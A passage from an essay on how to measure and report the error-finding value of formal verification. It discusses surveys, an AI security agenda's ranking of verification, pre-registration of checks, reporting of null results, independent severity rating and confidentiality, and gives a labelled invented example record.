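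Gleirscher and Marmsoler surveyed a wider group of 216 professionals from industry and universities in Europe and North America. The respondents intended to use formal methods more than they had before, which suggests they considered them useful, but they also found them difficult to use. This survey is a better guide to what practitioners think, although people with no interest in formal methods are less likely to complete a questionnaire about them. Intending to use a method is also weak evidence of how many errors it finds.

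*AI Security Priorities* (2026) ranks formal verification of security properties ninth in importance on its agenda for the field. It describes verification as a guarantee that AI systems and the infrastructure around them "behave exactly as intended". That is too strong, because a proof covers the specification and not the intention, as the IronFleet case shows. Later it says, more carefully, that verification can't eliminate all risks but can secure many vulnerable components. The high rank means that its contributors expect verification to matter, and they may be right even though nobody has yet counted many errors in AI systems.

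A survey could be much more useful if respondents instead listed the pilots they had worked on, how many serious errors each one found and whether anyone published the result. People would forget some of the disappointing pilots, but even a rough estimate of the share of pilots that were published would help to correct the published averages.

### A standard for reporting

Medical researchers register many of their trials before they start, so that others can see which trials' results were never reported. A team planning a formal check could likewise register in advance which system and modules it will check, which requirements it will formalise, what it will count as an error and who will judge severity. Analysts will want to add properties as they learn about the system, which is fine as long as the report keeps the later ones separate.

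Galois has already done part of this for WireGuard. It named its target, about 1,200 lines of deployed code, before the work was complete, and called the attempt "win-win" whether or not the proof succeeds. That makes it harder to abandon a failure quietly or switch to easier code. In a full registration, the team would also specify how it will count and grade any errors it finds.

The report should then list every module, including those where the tool ran out of memory and those where it found nothing. A null result isn't empty. If a team checks 20 similar modules and finds no serious errors, the true average is probably no more than 0.15 per module. At that average, the chance of finding none in all 20 would be only

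`e^(−20 × 0.15) = e^(−3) ≈ 5%`

This limit applies only to errors the tool can find, but it would help a manager decide whether to check a twenty-first module.

Someone from outside both the project and the verification team should rate severity, without knowing which method found each error. The team should also return after testing, and again after a period in service, to record what the formal check missed. The result could be as short as this invented record:

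| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Registered in advance | 8 modules with 120 requirements |
| Completed | 5 modules (the tool gave no answer on the other 3) |
| Findings | 40, of which the project's engineers confirmed 22 |
| Serious errors, according to the outside rater | 2, both in the same module |
| Found later in the 5 completed modules by testing or in service | 6 errors, 1 of them serious |
| Effort | 500 hours, including 60 spent on rejected findings |

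A conventional paper about the same work might report 22 errors in five modules. The full record also shows that three modules produced no result, that four of the completed modules had no serious errors that the check could find, and that the check caught two of the three serious errors now known.

Confidentiality is the main obstacle to fuller reporting. Few companies will publish a list of dangerous faults in their own products, and promising to do so could discourage them from looking for faults. A regulator could hold the full records and publish only totals for a whole industry. VTT's clients already let it publish combined figures as long as nobody can tell which plant an error came from. An industry total that included severity grades and the number of modules without errors would reveal little more about any one plant.
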